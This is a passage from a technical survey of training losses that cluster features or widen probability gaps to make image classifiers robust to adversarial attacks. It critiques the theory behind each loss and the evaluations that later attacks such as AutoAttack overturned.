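‖h − cₜ‖² − 1/(k − 1) · Σⱼ≠ₜ ( ‖h − cⱼ‖² + ‖cₜ − cⱼ‖² )

The first term is centre loss without the factor of ½. The second subtracts the average squared distance from the features to the other classes' centres, so the loss falls as the features move away from them. The third subtracts the average squared distance between the true class's centre and the other centres, which spreads the centres out. Training minimises the sum of this loss and cross-entropy.

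Taken one at a time, the terms seem to give compactness and separation, but together they behave differently. In the gradient with respect to h, the first term contributes 2h and the second contributes −2h, so h cancels and leaves

gradient = 2 · ( average of the other centres − cₜ )

Every image of the class therefore gets the same push wherever its features already are. Suppose that there are two classes and one feature, with centres at −5 and 5. For an image of the class at 5, the loss works out as −20h − 100. That is −200 at the centre, −300 at h = 10 and −1,100 at h = 50, so the loss keeps falling as the features overshoot their own centre. (With plain distances in place of squared ones, it would stop falling at the centre.)

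The formula also doesn't fix the scale of the features and centres. Multiplying them all by ten multiplies the loss by 100, so once the loss is negative, scaling them up lowers it further without changing which centre is nearest to each image.

Mustafa and colleagues show plots in which the features of test images form clearer clusters at deeper layers, so their training evidently separated the classes. They drew the plots with t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two without preserving distances, so the plots are a poor guide to how compact the clusters are. Another figure shows the features of a few images staying with the true class under PGD attack, but so few examples can't show how often that happens.

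The loss acts at several depths. In a 110-layer network for CIFAR-10, side branches collect features after the third and fourth stages, and these and the last hidden layer each have their own centres and their own copy of the loss. The network trains on cross-entropy for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set, and then on the combined loss for 300. Mustafa and colleagues tested different placements with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 0.03:

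| Where the loss acts | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (cross-entropy only) | 90.80 | 0.01 |
| First stage | 74.30 | 0.01 |
| Last hidden layer | 91.11 | 13.56 |
| Fourth stage and last hidden layer | 90.63 | 20.70 |
| Third and fourth stages and last hidden layer | 90.45 | 27.23 |

They also tried other distance-based losses in the same positions. Centre loss left 6.93% accuracy. Contrastive loss, which pulls together pairs of images from the same class and pushes apart pairs from different classes, left 24.5%. Triplet loss, which compares each image with one from its own class and one from another, left 25.5%.

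Training with the prototype loss took about seven times as long as with cross-entropy. Each epoch took 102.9 seconds instead of 25.9, and training needed 300 epochs instead of 164. This sevenfold increase in time is close to the eightfold increase in gradient computations for adversarial training with seven PGD steps.

The paper's introduction reports 46.7% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.03, much higher than the figure in the table above. Mustafa and colleagues got this result by combining the prototype loss with training on adversarial examples from PGD. With the same loss and only clean images, accuracy was 27.2%. The 46.7% therefore reflects both the loss and adversarial training, which takes more computation and which such a loss is meant to replace.

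Mustafa and colleagues checked for gradient masking and found results that count against it. PGD was stronger than the one-step FGSM, attacks with full access to the network were stronger than attacks transferred from another network, and accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation budget grew. They also used the sum of cross-entropy and the prototype loss as the attack's objective, so that the attack used the learned centres, and accuracy fell only from 27.2% to 27.09%. But the prototype term pushes an attacked image towards the average of the nine wrong centres, and an attacker needs to reach only one of them.

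### What the separation argument leaves out

The loss comes with a geometric argument for robustness. Changing an image in every way the budget allows produces features that fill a region around the original features, and r is the greatest distance from the middle of that region to its edge. Mustafa and colleagues state in Proposition 2 of their paper that the classifier is guaranteed to be robust within the budget if the two closest images from different classes have features more than 2r apart.

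If two images are more than 2r apart and the region around each has a radius of at most r, the regions can't overlap, so some boundary could separate them. The network's boundary may still cross one of the regions. If the images are 10 apart and r = 4, a boundary halfway between them is safe, but one at a distance of 2 from either image is not.

The more serious difficulty is r, the distance an attacker can move the features. The loss includes only the features of unmodified images, so it can't measure or limit r. Multiplying all the features by ten makes both the gap between the classes and r ten times larger.

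A version of the argument that does work needs one more quantity. Suppose that the classifier picks the nearest centre, and that an image's features are at distance a from their own centre and b from the nearest wrong one. If an attacker moves the features by s, the distance to the right centre is at most a + s and the distance to any wrong one is at least b − s. The prediction therefore can't change while s is below (b − a) / 2. If the features move by at most K per unit of change in the image, the image is safe at every budget below

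(b − a) / 2K

This is the earlier rule, logit margin divided by slope, with distances in place of logits. When the centres are images and the classifier measures distances between pixels, K is 1 and the guarantee needs no further work. A deep network has many layers between the pixels and the features, and K can be very large. Losses that compact and separate the classes reduce a and increase b but do not constrain K, so the guaranteed distance may grow, stay the same or shrink.

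### Fixed centres and the Max-Mahalanobis loss

Pang and colleagues removed two of these problems, the drifting centres and the free scale. They choose the centres before training and never move them. The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss is then just half the squared distance to the right one:

loss = ½ ‖h − μₜ‖²

This is the formula for centre loss, with fixed centres μ. No cross-entropy term is necessary, because fixed centres can't collapse to one point. (The name refers to the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for a different spread in each direction. Here the spread is the same in every direction, so it is ordinary distance.)

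All the centres have the same length, 10 in the main experiments, and the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible. With two classes, the centres are the ends of a line segment. With three they are the corners of an equilateral triangle, and with four the corners of a regular tetrahedron. An algorithm builds larger sets one centre at a time, choosing each new centre's coordinates so that it makes the same angle with all the earlier ones. For ten classes, that angle is about 96 degrees and any two centres are 14.9 apart.

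In 2018, Pang and colleagues used the same kind of centres in an earlier loss with a softmax. The logit for class i was minus half the squared distance from h to μᵢ. Expanding the square gives a term ‖h‖² that is the same for every class, so the softmax cancels it, just as h cancelled out of the prototype loss's gradient. This leaves ordinary cross-entropy with fixed weights, which doesn't pull features towards the centre unless the softmax is dropped.

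Pang and colleagues base their theory of why the pull should give robustness on a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues that robust training can require far more data than ordinary training. CIFAR-10 has a fixed number of images, but a loss can pack their features more densely, and Pang and colleagues suggest that each image would then have enough close neighbours for robust learning. They define the density near a point as the number of training features in a small region divided by the region's volume.

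Cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits, so features with a low loss can lie anywhere far enough on the right side of the boundary. Some variants with learned centres even drive them off towards infinity. Under the new loss, images with loss C all lie on a sphere of radius √(2C) around their centre. With d features, Pang and colleagues find that the density is proportional to

(number of images in the class × share of them with loss near C) / C^((d−1)/2)

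which rises steeply as the loss falls. (The exponent should be (d − 2)/2, because the shell between two nearby values of the loss gets thicker as C shrinks. The difference hardly matters when d is large.) The number of images in the formula also favours the new loss. For cross-entropy, the corresponding count covers only images that share both a true class and a closest rival. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, that is fewer than two images on average, compared with 1,300 for a whole class.

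The density calculation covers only unmodified training images, so a denser cluster gives no information about the altered images around each of them. Density also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Shrinking the centres and features tenfold multiplies the density by 10 to the power d without changing any image's class. Tramèr and colleagues call the paper's theory "mostly unrelated to the actual defense proposal", which seems fair, so the case for the loss depends on the experiments.

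### How Pang and colleagues tested it

The main experiments used the 32-layer network on CIFAR-10. The table gives percentage accuracy under untargeted PGD at 8/255. The Gaussian mixture loss, by Wan and colleagues, uses learned centres and spreads inside a softmax and adds a margin.

| Training loss | Clean | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Cross-entropy with centre loss | 92.8 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
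| Gaussian mixture loss | 92.5 | 19.8 | 4.9 |
| Max-Mahalanobis centres inside a softmax | 92.4 | 16.5 | 9.7 |
| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, random centres | 92.3 | 29.2 | 18.4 |
| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss | 92.7 | 36.0 | 24.8 |

In these results, the loss matched cross-entropy on clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy about sevenfold, with little extra computation. Most of the gain remained when centres of the same length were placed randomly, which Pang and colleagues interpret as support for the density theory. They also ran PGD for 100 and 200 steps and report that accuracy had stabilised by 50 steps.

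They also ran SPSA, which estimates gradients from queries. Accuracy was 57% when each estimate averaged 128 samples, 41% with 4,096 and 37% with 8,192. Pang and colleagues took this as convergence towards the PGD result and as evidence against gradient masking. The 37% is close to the 36.0% under ten steps of PGD. But accuracy still fell by four points between 4,096 and 8,192 samples, and 50 steps of PGD lowered it to 24.8%, so the SPSA result overstates the network's robust accuracy.

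The same paper's results for the Carlini and Wagner attack were less flattering. The attack needed an average change of 0.07 in Euclidean distance for the cross-entropy network, 0.17 for the Max-Mahalanobis network and 0.63 for a network that Pang and colleagues had adversarially trained with cross-entropy. The new loss more than doubled the distance, but 0.17 is only about a third of the usual L2 budget of 0.5.

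### Moving away from one centre or towards another

Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences in 2020, including the Max-Mahalanobis loss. They first looked at the network's logits, which score each class by how close the features are to its centre. The largest logit tended to be near 0 and the rest near −200. These values fit the geometry if each logit is minus a squared distance. Features exactly at their own centre would then get 0 for the true class and −14.9², or about −222, for each of the others. With gaps this large, the softmax saturates and the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes.

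Dividing the logits by a large constant had broken defensive distillation, so Tramèr and colleagues tried it here. Accuracy fell only from 24% to 18%. They then dropped cross-entropy and attacked the distances directly. For each wrong class i, PGD minimised

‖h − μᵢ‖²

and the attack succeeded if any of the nine wrong classes worked. This left less than 0.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.031.

The two papers give conflicting accounts of the original tests. Tramèr and colleagues write that the defence came without any analysis of adaptive attacks and that its evaluation relied on standard attacks such as PGD on cross-entropy. Pang and colleagues devote a section to adaptive attacks and state that all their results for the new loss use them. Their untargeted PGD maximised the distance from the true class's centre, and their targeted PGD minimised the distance to the centre of a chosen wrong class.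 Tramèr and colleagues used the same targeted objective.

Pang and colleagues' account fits the reported accuracies better. When Croce and Hein later ran a cross-entropy attack on a 110-layer version of the network, its accuracy was still 89.48%. Pang and colleagues had reported 31.4% for that version, which they could hardly have reached with ordinary cross-entropy. They had adapted their attacks to the defence, but not well enough.

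The untargeted attack's weak point was its objective, because moving features away from the right centre does not necessarily bring them closer to a wrong one. Suppose the features start at their own centre, 10 from the origin, and move another 10 straight outwards. The loss is then ½ · 10², or 50, but the prediction is still correct because the nearest wrong centre is 23.3 away and the right one only 10. If the features instead moved 7.5 towards the nearest wrong centre, they would reach the boundary, where the loss is only about 28. Maximising this loss therefore favours the harmless change over the one that is about to succeed. Tramèr and colleagues call this fault an inconsistent loss.

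Pang and colleagues' tables show a sign of this fault. Any image that a targeted attack pushes into its chosen class also counts as a success for an untargeted attack, so a good untargeted attack should leave no more accuracy than a targeted one. At a budget of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, the 50-step untargeted attack left 17.5% accuracy and the targeted one left 13.4%. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, they left 21.9% and 15.1% at 8/255. SPSA couldn't reveal the problem because it estimates the gradient of the same objectives that PGD used. The Carlini and Wagner attack did use a consistent objective, which compared the distance to a wrong centre with the distance to the right one, and it gave the discouraging result of 0.17.

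The targeted attack had no such fault, yet accuracy under it at 8/255 was 26.6% in Pang and colleagues' tests and under 0.5% in Tramèr and colleagues'. Pang and colleagues appear to have tried one wrong class for each image, while Tramèr and colleagues tried all nine. That could explain most of the difference, though neither paper isolates this factor. Targeting a single class defeated about 71% of the images that the network classified correctly. At that rate, nine independent attempts per image would defeat practically every image, and although the attempts aren't independent, even partial independence would lower accuracy a lot.

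Geometry may also explain why rescaling the logits helped so little. Dividing them by a very large number makes the softmax probabilities nearly equal, so the gradient of cross-entropy gives every wrong class about the same weight. The contributions of the nine wrong classes then add up to a single direction, from the correct class's centre towards the origin, which is equally far from all ten centres. Features that start at their centre have to move a distance of 10 to reach the origin, but only 7.5 to reach the boundary with one particular wrong class.

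### The re-tests with AutoAttack

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on networks from both lines of work, and on a third defence by Taghanaki and colleagues (2019). The third defence trains on distances from centres and also builds them into the network's layers, using radial basis functions, whose values depend on those distances. The table gives accuracies in per cent, for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in the first two rows and for the handwritten digits of MNIST at 0.3 in the third.

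| Defence | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype conformity | 89.16 | 8.16 | 1.13 | 0.71 | 33.91 | 0.28 | 32.32 |
| Max-Mahalanobis | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Radial basis | 98.86 | 30.50 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 64.25 |

All three end at or near zero, but the original tests went wrong in different ways.

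The main fault in the prototype network's original evaluation seems to have been a weak attack. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy uses the same loss as Mustafa and colleagues' PGD, but it takes 100 steps instead of ten and adapts the step size, and it reduced accuracy to 8.16%. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, was much less effective than the attacks with full access to the network. The network therefore passes the usual check for gradient masking, as Mustafa and colleagues correctly reported, but that check does not show whether an attack used enough steps.

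The origin of the 32.32% is unclear. Croce and Hein list it as the reported figure, but it is not in the tables of either version of the paper. The nearest published figure is on the code page of Mustafa and colleagues, which lists 31.10% under PGD and 89.55% on clean images. The network Croce and Hein tested had a similar clean accuracy of 89.16%, so it too was probably trained only on clean images. If so, the re-test contradicts the 27% to 32% for the loss alone but does not test the 46.7% for the combination with adversarial training.

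The Max-Mahalanobis network shows severe saturation. The cross-entropy attack barely lowered its accuracy, while the DLR attack, which is unaffected by the scale of the logits, found an adversarial example for every image. Even without full access to the model, Square Attack lowered accuracy far more than the cross-entropy attack did. Tramèr and colleagues had left it as an exercise to test whether PGD on the logit margin would also bring this defence's accuracy towards zero. Croce and Hein came close to answering this, since DLR is a rescaled logit margin and an untargeted version of their DLR attack reduced accuracy to 0.49%.

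On the radial-basis network, the gradient-free attack succeeded on every image, while Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 30.50%. Ordinary PGD with the same loss was clearly more effective than Auto-PGD, and Croce and Hein suspect that defences showing this pattern distort the loss surface. Switching the attacker's loss to DLR was enough to avoid the problem.

### What tight clusters do and don't imply

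Zero robust accuracy also puts a lower limit on how fast the Max-Mahalanobis network's features change with the pixels. With centres of length 10, features that sit at their own class's centre must move at least 7.5 before the prediction changes. The attacks achieved this for every image without changing any pixel value by more than 0.031. Wherever the loss has pulled features onto their centre, they therefore move at least 240 per unit of change in the pixels.

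A much smaller slope is enough to tell the classes apart. Suppose a cat photograph and a truck photograph differ by at most 0.8 in any pixel value. The features have to move 14.9 along the straight path between them, so the average slope is about 19. A network that spread this movement evenly along the path would shift its features by only 0.6 within the budget, and an attack in that direction would fail. Another network could make the whole jump within 0.031 of the cat photograph. Both networks have a loss of exactly zero on the two photographs, so training does not favour the first.

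Compactness on clean images is thus compatible with robustness but doesn't produce it. Moving the class centres further apart doesn't help by itself either, because the features must then change more over the same distance between images, so their average slope rises in proportion.

Compactness also does not make attacks easy to detect. Pang and colleagues suggest that an image's distance from the nearest centre measures how uncertain the prediction is, which may be true for ordinary images. But they also point out that an attacker who minimises the distance to a wrong centre can produce images that the network assigns to the wrong class with high confidence. Because such an image lies close to the wrong centre, it looks like an especially typical member of that class.

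The loss may still have had a small real effect. Saturation can't explain the increase from 0.07 to 0.17 under the Carlini and Wagner attack, because that attack uses a consistent objective that avoids the softmax. A stronger attack might have found smaller changes, though, and a gain of this size makes no practical difference at the standard budgets.

More recent work on prototypes adds the missing information by training on attacked images. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) uses a similar loss that pulls features towards the right prototype and pushes them away from the wrong ones. It updates the prototypes with only clean images, which keeps them stable, but trains the feature layers on both clean and adversarial images. Its loss therefore also penalises features that move too far under attack, which clustering on clean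 images alone cannot do.

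## Widening the gap between predicted probabilities

Losses that cluster features assume that each class should have a particular shape in feature space. Two other losses avoid that assumption by acting on the softmax probabilities. An attacker has to make some wrong class more probable than the true one, which should be harder if even the most probable wrong class starts with a much lower probability. Guided complement entropy is designed to widen this gap by making all the wrong classes equally improbable. The probabilistically compact loss penalises any gap between the true class and a wrong one that is smaller than a fixed size.

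Neither loss requires adversarial examples during training. In tests by the losses' designers, both gave higher accuracy under PGD than cross-entropy, but the results also showed signs that the attacks were failing.

### Flattening the wrong classes

Cross-entropy depends only on pₜ, the probability of the true class, so the loss is the same whether the remaining probability goes to one wrong class or is shared among nine. *Complement Objective Training* (2019) describes a second loss that encourages the network to spread the remaining probability evenly, and reports that networks trained with both losses resisted one-step attacks. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2019) tried a many-step attack on such a network and measured 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They suspected that the gradients of the two losses were competing, so they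 combined both aims in a single loss.

Let qᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pₜ), which is wrong class i's share of the total probability of all the wrong classes. For k classes, guided complement entropy is

loss = pₜ^α · Σᵢ≠ₜ qᵢ log qᵢ / log(k − 1)

The sum is the negative of the entropy of the shares. After the division by log(k − 1), it is 0 when one wrong class has all the remaining probability and −1 when all the wrong classes have equal shares. (The published formula has an extra minus sign, which would reward concentrating the probability on one rival. The version above matches the published description.)

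Without the guiding factor pₜ^α, a network could minimize the sum by giving every class the same probability. The factor prevents this because the loss can approach −1 only if pₜ approaches 1. It also makes the loss depend less on how evenly probability is spread over the wrong classes while pₜ is still low.

For the cat photograph with logits of 3, 1 and 0, "dog" has 73% of the wrong classes' total probability and "truck" has 27%. With α = 1/3, the loss is −0.79. Splitting that total equally between the two classes lowers the loss to −0.94, reduces the probability of "dog" from 0.11 to 0.08, and raises the logit margin from 2 to 2.38. For a given pₜ, the highest wrong-class probability is always smallest when all the wrong classes are equally likely.

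The new loss did not increase the error rate on ordinary images if α was well chosen. With α = 1/3, a 56-layer residual network had a 7.18% error rate on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.99% for cross-entropy. With α = 1/2, however, the error rate on CIFAR-100 was 40.59% instead of 31.9%.

Chen and colleagues attacked the networks with FGSM, PGD and two variants of PGD. The basic iterative method (BIM) starts from the unaltered image instead of a random point. The momentum iterative method (MIM) also starts from the unaltered image, and combines each new gradient with the earlier ones. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10. The smallest budget, 0.04, is slightly larger than the usual 8/255.

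| Attack | Cross-entropy, 0.04 | Guided, 0.04 | Guided, 0.12 | Guided, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 14.76 | 41.22 | 14.82 | 11.81 |
| BIM, 10 steps | 0.25 | 19.59 | 3.03 | 1.97 |
| MIM, 40 steps | 0.0 | 15.44 | 13.10 | 12.69 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 0.0 | 5.91 | 1.89 | 1.66 |

The gain over cross-entropy is 26 points under FGSM but only 6 under PGD. Most of the apparent robustness therefore disappears under a moderately strong attack, and AutoAttack might remove the rest.

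The reason may be that the network's gradient is exactly zero at many of the unaltered images, which would fit the results on MNIST. An attack that starts at such an image never moves, whatever the budget, but PGD's random start can move it to a point with a usable gradient. At a budget of 0.3, PGD left 2.22% accuracy, while MIM left 38.78% with the same number of steps. BIM left 33.45%, about one point less than at a budget of 0.2. Guided complement entropy makes saturation likely, since raising the true class's logit always lowers the loss a little further.

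Zero gradients can't explain why MIM was less effective on CIFAR-10, because BIM starts from the same images and reduced accuracy to 1.97% at the largest budget.

Flattening the probabilities may also weaken attacks without moving the decision boundary. When the wrong classes have equal probabilities, the cross-entropy gradient favours none of them, as with the rescaled Max-Mahalanobis network. Attacking each wrong class in turn would avoid this problem.

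Chen and colleagues cite *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), which studies the smallest change that can alter a prediction, as theoretical proof of the value of a wider gap. That paper introduces a robustness score called CLEVER, which divides the gap between two classes' outputs by an estimate of the steepest slope of that gap near the image. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that most of the effort goes into estimating the slope, which is done by sampling gradients around the image. Guided complement entropy has no term for that slope, so widening the gap does not necessarily improve the score.

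### Where attacks land

Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Probabilistically Compact Loss with Logit Constraints*, began by attacking ordinary networks on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images with FGSM and MIM, raising the perturbation budget in small increments. Whenever an image was newly misclassified, they checked how the network had ranked that wrong class for the unaltered image.

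On CIFAR-10, the wrong class that a model predicted after an attack was usually the one it had ranked second before the attack. CIFAR-100 showed a similar trend. With larger perturbation budgets, FGSM more often led the model to predict the class it had ranked third, fourth or fifth, possibly because the attack's single long step overshot the nearest decision boundary.

Studies of datasets with more classes have found much the same. *On the reversibility of adversarial attacks* (Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2022) tested a 50-layer network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The second most likely class became the prediction for 41% of FGSM's adversarial examples and 66% of those from DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps towards whichever class boundary seems closest. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) collected 289,244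 adversarial examples that also fooled a network other than the one used to make them. About 71% of them ended up in one of the top five classes for the original image. With hundreds of classes, it is therefore safer to say that adversarial examples tend to end up in one of the top few classes than to say they end up in the second.

With FGSM and MIM, the attack's cross-entropy loss explains part of the pattern, because its gradient gives the most weight to the most probable wrong class. DeepFool provides better evidence about the network itself, because it compares estimated distances to the decision boundaries.

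Li and colleagues explain the pattern by assuming a limit on how fast the probabilities can change as the image changes. The smallest change in the probabilities that alters the prediction lowers the true class's probability and raises the runner-up's, each by half the gap between them. They conclude that switching the prediction to the runner-up should also require the smallest change to the image.

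The most probable wrong class may not be the easiest target if some wrong classes respond to changes in the image more strongly than others. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) proves a bound that accounts for this. It divides each wrong class's gap to the predicted class by the steepest slope of that gap within a chosen region around the image, and guarantees the smallest of the resulting distances. Suppose the predicted class is "cat", "dog" is 2 behind with a slope of 100, and "truck" is 3 behind with a slope of 300. The boundary with "dog" is at least 0.02 away, but the boundary with the less probable "truck" is only guaranteed to be at least 0.01 away. For a linear classifier these are the exact distances, so "truck" is the easier target.

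An attacker can also target classes other than the second most likely one. When Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues aimed a version of FGSM at each image's least likely class, the 50-layer network classified only 0.01% of the attacked images correctly. Making the network more robust against the second most likely class would not necessarily stop such an attack.

### A hinge on the probability gaps

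From this pattern, Li and colleagues conclude that training should concentrate on separating the true class from its most probable rivals. Their probabilistically compact loss for one image is

loss = Σⱼ≠ₜ max( 0, pⱼ + ξ − pₜ )

Each term is a hinge that is zero when the true class leads class j by at least the margin ξ (xi) and grows steadily as the lead falls below that. Li and colleagues sum over all the wrong classes because the most probable ones change during training. They reason that classes which already satisfy the margin will add nothing to the sum.

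They set ξ to 0.995, which nearly removes the focus on the strongest rivals. When pₜ is below 0.995, no wrong class can satisfy the margin, so every term is positive. The terms then add up to

1 + (k − 1)ξ − k · pₜ

which for ten classes is 9.955 − 10pₜ. The individual wrong probabilities have disappeared. Suppose that two cat photographs both have pₜ = 0.6, but "dog" gets the whole remaining 0.4 in one, while nine classes share it equally in the other. The gaps to the strongest rival are 0.2 and 0.56, yet both photographs have a loss of 3.955.

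When pₜ is below 0.995, the gradient of the new loss with respect to the logits is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by k · pₜ. The loss therefore pushes each such image's logits in the same direction as cross-entropy and changes only the relative weight of the images. With ten classes, an image with pₜ = 0.9 has nine times the weight it has under cross-entropy, while one with pₜ = 0.01 has a tenth. The loss can single out the stronger rival classes only when pₜ is above 0.995, where the prediction is already almost certain.

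This weighting also explains why the network needs a warm-up with cross-entropy, which Li and colleagues note on their code page. At the start of training, pₜ is small for most images, and a confidently misclassified image contributes almost nothing. In their main experiments on colour images, they trained for 150 epochs with cross-entropy and then 150 with the new loss, and they trained the comparison network for 300 epochs with cross-entropy.

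Unlike cross-entropy, the hinge can reach zero. With ten classes, this happens at a logit margin between 6 and 7.6, depending on how evenly the wrong classes share the remaining probability. After that, larger logits don't reduce the hinge any further.

Li and colleagues report that their method increased the average gap between the predicted probabilities of the true class and the most probable other class from 0.527 to 0.558 on the CIFAR-100 test images. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the gap rose from 0.131 to 0.231. But a gap in probability is no better as evidence of robustness than a gap in logits, because multiplying every logit by ten would widen both.

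### The penalty on the logit gap

Li and colleagues added a second term, the logit constraint, because a wide gap is little use if a small change to the image can close it. The term is meant to limit how steeply the gap changes with the image. Its derivation begins soundly. The logit margin g equals the difference between the log-probabilities of the true class and its strongest rival, so the gradient of g shows how quickly an attacker can close the gap.

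Calculating that gradient during training would take extra computation, so they estimate its size from the fall in g under the worst allowed change δ:

slope ≈ ( g(x) − g(x + δ) ) / ‖δ‖

They then assume that the network still classifies the attacked image correctly, which means that g(x + δ) is above zero. The fall in g must then be less than g(x), and so

slope < g(x) / ‖δ‖

The right-hand side contains no gradient and can be computed without running an attack. Li and colleagues conclude that keeping g(x) below some constant C′ also keeps the slope low.

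The inequality assumes that the worst allowed change does not alter the prediction, which is what the loss is supposed to achieve. The linear classifier in the first section had a g of 2 and a slope of 100. At a budget of 8/255, the inequality would put the slope below 64. It fails because the worst allowed change lowers g to −1.14, altering the prediction. The inequality therefore holds for images that are already robust and fails for vulnerable ones.

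Reducing g may do harm even when an image is already robust. With g = 2 and a slope of 50, the boundary is 2/50 = 0.04 away. Halving g alone brings it to 0.02, which is inside the budget, so the image is no longer robust. Halving all the logits halves both the gap and the slope, which leaves the boundary at 0.04. The penalty falls in both cases. The boundary moves away only if the slope falls by a larger factor than the gap, and the penalty does not favour such a change.

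Hein and Andriushchenko approached the same ratio differently. They observed that common losses already widen the gap, so they penalised the slope. They also described an ideal robust classifier as nearly constant around each image, with sharp transitions between classes. Such a classifier can have a large gap and hardly any slope near the image, and a penalty on the gap would work against it. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) treats a logit margin close to zero as a sign of vulnerability, the opposite of the assumption behind the logit constraint.

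Another problem arises in turning the constraint into a penalty. The term that Li and colleagues add for each image is

λ · ( max(0, g) − C′ )

with λ = 0.05. C′ is a constant, so its gradient is zero, and training proceeds identically whether C′ is 1, 100 or −5. The formula therefore has no threshold below which the penalty stops. It pushes down a gap of 0.1 as hard as a gap of 20, and stops only when g reaches zero and the network is about to misclassify the image. To enforce the constraint as derived, the penalty would have to be λ · max(0, g − C′).

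The penalty and the hinge have opposing effects. If a network with ten classes could set the logits for each image freely, the combined loss would be lowest at a pₜ of about 0.995, with a logit margin between 5.3 and 7.5. The loss therefore favors logits of a certain size, which should reduce the risk of saturation, but it doesn't control how quickly the logits change as the image changes.

### The main results

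In the main CIFAR-10 tests, VGG-13 trained with Li and colleagues' loss had 91.2% accuracy on unmodified images, compared with 91.6% for cross-entropy. Under 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.04, its accuracy was 27.6%, compared with 0.0% for cross-entropy. Li and colleagues also tested a 56-layer residual network, the type that Chen and colleagues had used, and its accuracy under attack was only 10.2%. That is still better than the 5.9% reported for guided complement entropy, but the benefit evidently depends a great deal on the architecture.

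The table gives percentage accuracy for VGG-13 with the new loss. For the transferred attacks, Li and colleagues computed the altered images on a separate network, without using VGG-13's gradients, and then tested them on VGG-13.

| Attack | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 53.1 | 30.3 | 18.7 |
| BIM | 29.0 | 21.0 | 20.0 |
| PGD | 27.6 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| MIM | 34.3 | 32.7 | 32.4 |
| PGD, transferred | 42.2 | 38.0 | 35.6 |
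| MIM, transferred | 42.0 | 16.3 | 11.2 |

The cross-entropy network had 0.0% accuracy under white-box BIM, PGD and MIM at all three budgets.

### Three arguments against gradient masking

Li and colleagues give three arguments that their loss doesn't rely on gradient masking, based on the warning signs described by Athalye and colleagues and in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Their own results contradict each argument in at least one place.

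They first state that many-step attacks were more successful than one-step FGSM. This holds on CIFAR-10 at 0.04, but at 0.2 FGSM was more successful than two of them, leaving 18.7% accuracy compared with 20.0% for BIM and 32.4% for MIM. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, FGSM at 0.2 left 17.1%, while even PGD left 21.0%. The cross-entropy networks show no such reversal on these two datasets.

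On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, FGSM lowered accuracy more than BIM did, which is odd because BIM repeats FGSM in smaller steps and is usually the stronger attack. At a budget of 0.1, the network trained with cross-entropy had 26.2% accuracy under FGSM and 55.8% under BIM, while the network trained with the new loss had 62.8% and 82.5%. Since the odd result also appears with ordinary cross-entropy training, the likely cause is how Li and colleagues set up BIM.

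Their description of that setup also doesn't match their results. They specify ten BIM steps of 0.01, which can't change any pixel value by more than 0.1, so budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 should have given identical results. Yet the cross-entropy network's accuracy on KMNIST fell from 55.8% to 28.7% and then 16.8% as the budget grew. They must have used other settings for at least some of these tests.

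An ordinary network is not always a reliable baseline, because its gradients can vanish too. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports vanishing gradients in many conventionally trained networks. Correcting for them on a simple CIFAR-10 network, trained without a penalty on large weights, lowered accuracy by a further 8.7 points under FGSM and 0.9 under PGD. Vanishing gradients can't explain the KMNIST result, though, since FGSM uses the gradient at the unaltered image and was the more successful attack.

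The second argument is that black-box attacks were less successful than white-box attacks. On CIFAR-10, this holds for PGD but not for MIM. At a budget of 0.2, accuracy was 32.4% under white-box MIM but 11.2% under transferred MIM, so changes computed on a different network did more harm than those computed from the network's own gradients. The same reversal occurs at 0.12 on CIFAR-10 and at both of the larger budgets on SVHN.

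MIM's failures probably came from misleading gradients, as happens on a rough loss surface. Zero gradients at the unaltered images can't be the whole explanation, because FGSM would then have failed on the same images, and it left only 18.7% accuracy. A rough surface would also fit the combined loss, which limits saturation but does not smooth the surface.

The clearest contradiction is on CIFAR-100, where, at a perturbation budget of 0.015, ten steps of PGD left 52.6% accuracy and MIM left 48.9%, but the query-based SPSA left 22.1%. As *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) notes, gradient-based attacks should outperform SPSA unless the gradients are masked. They did so on the two comparison networks, where PGD left 0.4% accuracy after training with cross-entropy and 9.1% after training with guided complement entropy, while SPSA left 3.9% and 11.5%.

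More than half of the network's accuracy under PGD is therefore due to the weakness of that attack. Its true robust accuracy is at most 22.1%, at a perturbation budget less than half the usual 8/255. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy was 15.8% under PGD and 16.2% under SPSA, so PGD may not overstate the robustness of every network trained with this loss.

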